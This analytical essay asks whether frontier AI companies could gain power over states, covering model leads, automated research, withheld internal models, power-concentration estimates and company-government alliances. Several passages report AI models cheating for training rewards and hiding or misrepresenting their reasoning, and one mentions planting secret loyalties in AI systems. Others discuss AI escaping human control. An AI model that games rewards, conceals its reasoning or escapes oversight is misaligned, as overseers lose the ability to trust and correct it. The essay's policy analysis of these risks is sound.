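Cybersecurity already fits the first part of the argument. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws, and an organisation without a comparable model would have found fewer. But once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it whichever model they have, so a defender who uses a strong model for a few months keeps much of the benefit afterwards.

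The weaknesses in cryptography that became public in December are another example. The government learned of them from companies testing unreleased models, which is a serious form of dependence. But the remedy is cryptography based on different mathematics, which runs on ordinary computers without AI.

Armed forces can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, though this makes their operations slower and clumsier. Cotra's other examples, such as propaganda that could persuade people of almost anything and drones that could hunt down anyone in the world, are forecasts. Governments will probably need AI for more and more of their defence, but that doesn't mean they will always need AI as strong as the attacker's.

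### How close the leading companies are

Mythos Preview had one of the widest leads of 2026. In April it came first on 17 of the 18 benchmarks that Anthropic reported, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 77.8 against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5 before the month was over, and Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that it was nearly as good as Mythos at cyberattacks. Anthropic's lead therefore lasted less than a month in the field where it had considered Mythos too dangerous to release. The lead may have been longer in other fields, and Anthropic had been using Mythos internally before announcing it.

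Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were close again in November, and none had a lead over the others that would worry a government. All three released new flagship models between the 9th and the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and was three points behind on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Zvi notes. In Anthropic's own results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on one test of automating office work.

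### Whether automated research could separate them

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

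Those two findings are consistent. If AI did a share *s* of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 1 − *s* of the time it used to, so research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 26 percent, that is only 1.35 times as fast. The last column of the table shows how many months of progress at the old pace a three-month lead would then represent.

| Share of research done by AI | Largest speed-up | What a three-month lead is worth |
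|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.01 times | 3 months |
| 26 percent | 1.35 times | 4 months |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 months |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 12 months |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 30 months |

In this simple model, most of the speed-up comes near the end, so the absence of a doubling in September is only weak evidence against Cotra. The model also implies that a company could go from a modest speed-up to a very large one within a year if the share kept rising as it did over the summer.

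The true speed-up could be larger than the table allows, because AI also helps with the research that people lead and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also be smaller, because the last tenth of the work may be the hardest to automate, and because experiments need chips, which a company can't get more of just by having better ideas.

There are newer signs that AI progress is accelerating. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) covers a discussion of why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of AI progress had doubled, as the evaluator METR said. If METR is right, a three-month lead was worth about six months of progress at the earlier pace. The three leading companies were still level that month, so any acceleration had not yet put one of them ahead.

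Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicts that AI will improve much faster within a year or two, as it starts to automate AI research the way it has already begun to automate mathematics. He told Patel that, without a slowdown, there was about a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

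Christiano mainly fears that people will lose control of such systems. The company would then be overpowered along with everyone else, and its leverage over the government would not matter. He also thinks the labs' security is too weak to stop others from stealing a very powerful model or the methods behind it. A theft would be dangerous, but it would end the company's exclusive possession, which Cotra's argument depends on.

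Followers can also close a gap by copying, but a leader could make this much harder by keeping its best model to itself.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sell. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

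Neither company has announced such a decision. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week earlier, and that the debate is about other models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe.

Some of the evidence for stronger internal models is public. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that he had produced with a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, software that checks proofs step by step, and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

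A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis isn't necessarily good at making weapons, and nobody outside the companies has measured how far ahead the internal models are. More than one company has such models. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of mathematical results, and Google has begun producing proofs too. This suggests that the internal models are fairly close to each other, as the released ones are. But outsiders can't rule out that one company has a large lead it hasn't disclosed.

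Claims that a model is too dangerous to release also deserve some suspicion. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was marketing, or an excuse for having too few computers to serve the public. R&D World wrote that a computing shortage had probably influenced the decision. The November report is harder to dismiss this way because it relied on employees who criticised their own managers.

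However, those employees' main complaint weakens the last step of Cotra's argument. They said the strongest models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that some now hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. A chief executive who wanted to overpower a government would need AI that reliably obeyed orders, and if the employees are right, neither company has it.

Cotra proposes a law requiring developers to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from building a secret advantage. For the models Axios described, the law would force companies either to sell systems they consider unsafe or to stop using them. Stopping may be desirable, but it would also slow research into making those models safe.

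### What a company still needs from the state

A frontier developer's computers sit in large buildings at known addresses, and the state can order suppliers to cut off their electricity. The developer also needs a steady supply of new chips from other companies, police to keep intruders out, and courts to protect it. Anthropic survived its dispute with the Pentagon partly because a federal judge blocked the broadest order against it, and a company that defied the courts could hardly ask them for protection afterwards.

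The company also needs its staff, many of whom want more outside control of the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development, according to Infobae. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Cotra could reply that sufficiently advanced AI would remove these needs one at a time. Automated researchers, for example, can't resign. Making weapons would require factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide, but attacking the government's computers would not. The argument that a company couldn't become more powerful than a state is therefore strong if the company grows gradually, but weaker if it suddenly gains the ability to disable the state's response.

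Much depends on whether officials would notice in time. They can easily see a developer's data centres, power use and accounts, but it is much harder to see how much of its research AI is doing, which matters more for Cotra's argument. Zvi notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has called on the government to get much better visibility through reports on how far developers have automated their research.

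The companies have disclosed some of this voluntarily. Anthropic published its index, and OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluator. The White House accord adds little, because no public authority receives the auditors' reports (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026).

The East India Company is the usual example of a company with the powers of a state. Founded in London in 1600, it minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, according to Mukunda's Bloomberg column, relayed in Bulgarian as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*. After an uprising in 1857, the British government nationalised the company and took over its land and army.

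The East India Company overpowered states in India but never Britain, whose Parliament placed it under a government board in 1784. Its history is therefore more alarming for states that depend on a foreign company than for the company's home government. It also shows that a home government may be slow to act when its politicians profit from the company. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of members of the House of Commons held shares in the company or received payments from it. The company had just raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people.

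Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* calls SpaceX a new East India Company with far greater power and less outside control. This is hard to accept because SpaceX has no army, governs no territory, and needs the US government's permission to launch its rockets.

### The Forethought estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) in its newsletter on 26 November. The article puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points. The estimate for these routes is low mainly because the company's own government could see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

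Both figures are conditional on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what their controllers intend. If someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold, the company-only routes would add about 4 percentage points to their overall estimate. The figures also leave out the outcome Christiano fears most, in which nobody controls the AI.

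The event is also more extreme than a company defying its government. A developer might ignore an export order for years without controlling the future, so the chance of defiance could be higher than 8 percent.

The essay combines direct guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. A model like this can make someone's opinions consistent with each other without adding any evidence. Its results can also be very sensitive to its inputs. If a hypothetical route has four steps that must all succeed, its overall chance is 6 percent when each step has a 50 percent chance, 13 percent when each has 60 percent, and 24 percent when each has 70 percent. Nobody knows enough about superintelligence to tell a 50 percent step from a 70 percent one, and the essay gives wide ranges.

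Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, criticizes probabilities of catastrophe more broadly. They want people to examine the actual pathways, and the assumptions and mathematics behind numbers that look precise. The Forethought essay does describe its pathways and the obstacles on each, which is more useful than the totals.

Its ranking of the routes is more believable than the numbers, because the ranking rests on an obstacle that anyone can check. Other writers who take these dangers seriously have also found it hard to leave the government out. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, calls a chief executive becoming the world's effective dictator "an all-too-plausible possibility". Yet in one ending of that group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the AI escapes everyone's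 control, and in the other the government partly nationalises the industry before any company can take over.

### A head of government allied with a company

Heads of government play a part in most of the 23 percent. In one of the two likeliest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company.

In an alliance between an AI company and a head of government, each would remove the other's main obstacle. The company would no longer have to fear the state, because the person in charge of enforcing the law would be on its side. The head of government would get AI that could do the work of officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a head of state could use AI's strategic advice to place loyal systems in the military, while a chief executive could plant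 secret loyalties in systems that other people rely on.

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, which has limited rulers until now. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and a state could tax data centres instead of wages. Ball works at OpenAI but writes that the views are his own.

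Who has leverage over whom matters much less in such an alliance. The two partners could still bargain over their shares, and each would still have a fallback, but people outside the alliance would care little which partner got the better terms. They would need to know whether courts, legislators, rival developers or the armed forces could still stop them both.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused the two uses of its AI that would most help a leader rule without public cooperation. The Pentagon denied wanting either, but a supplier's ability to refuse such uses is one of the checks that an alliance between company and government would remove.

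An alliance could also form without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states respond to the public partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. As AI replaces that work, companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make them richer still. In conversation with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a similar outcome, in which elections continue and most people get richer while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

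Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) suggests that technology companies and populist governments already have a motive to help each other weaken independent courts and regulators, because both dislike these institutions, though for different reasons.

The events of 2026 give only partial support to this idea. According to Zvi, President Trump intervened in November to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Huang's resignation sent the market down sharply. Nvidia's importance to the market apparently gave it influence over the president, even as he influenced who ran the company. But Nvidia is a chipmaker, and the administration's relations with frontier developers have been less friendly. The administration blacklisted Anthropic, and its September accord included six companies, most of which compete with each other. A leader allied with several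 rivals would have more trouble keeping a secret than one allied with a single company.

A reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch also worried about that outcome, in which the executive branch would control which models were released and whose wishes they were trained to follow.

Cotra's other proposal is more useful against this danger. She wants the law to require developers to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that would stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Such a model could refuse an illegal order from a president or its maker. But someone independent of both would have to check the model. The proposal might also conflict with the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, which treated training a model to refuse certain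 tasks as a way of manipulating it.

### Public decisions in private hands

Companies can have a lot of public power without being able to defeat a state. Segal describes the leading labs as "indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". He thinks they could seize power if they achieved superintelligence, but he treats that as one possible future. For now, he sees the balance of power between American companies and their government as unsettled, but he has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China.

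Chesterman similarly distinguishes between kinds of power. States can regulate markets, restrict access to chips and impose costs on companies. The companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, the members of the United Nations committed themselves to making their own digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

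Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that public authority increasingly works through systems built by companies, though the companies aren't replacing the state. An agency may keep its full legal powers and still depend on a private model to decide whom to investigate.

This view fits the evidence from 2026 better than the claim that companies are overtaking their governments. For example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a configuration error gave one of its systems limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. Those decisions affected the safety of people far beyond the company, but no federal law required OpenAI to get an official's permission to resume. Congress could change that with an ordinary statute, and OpenAI would have to obey it.
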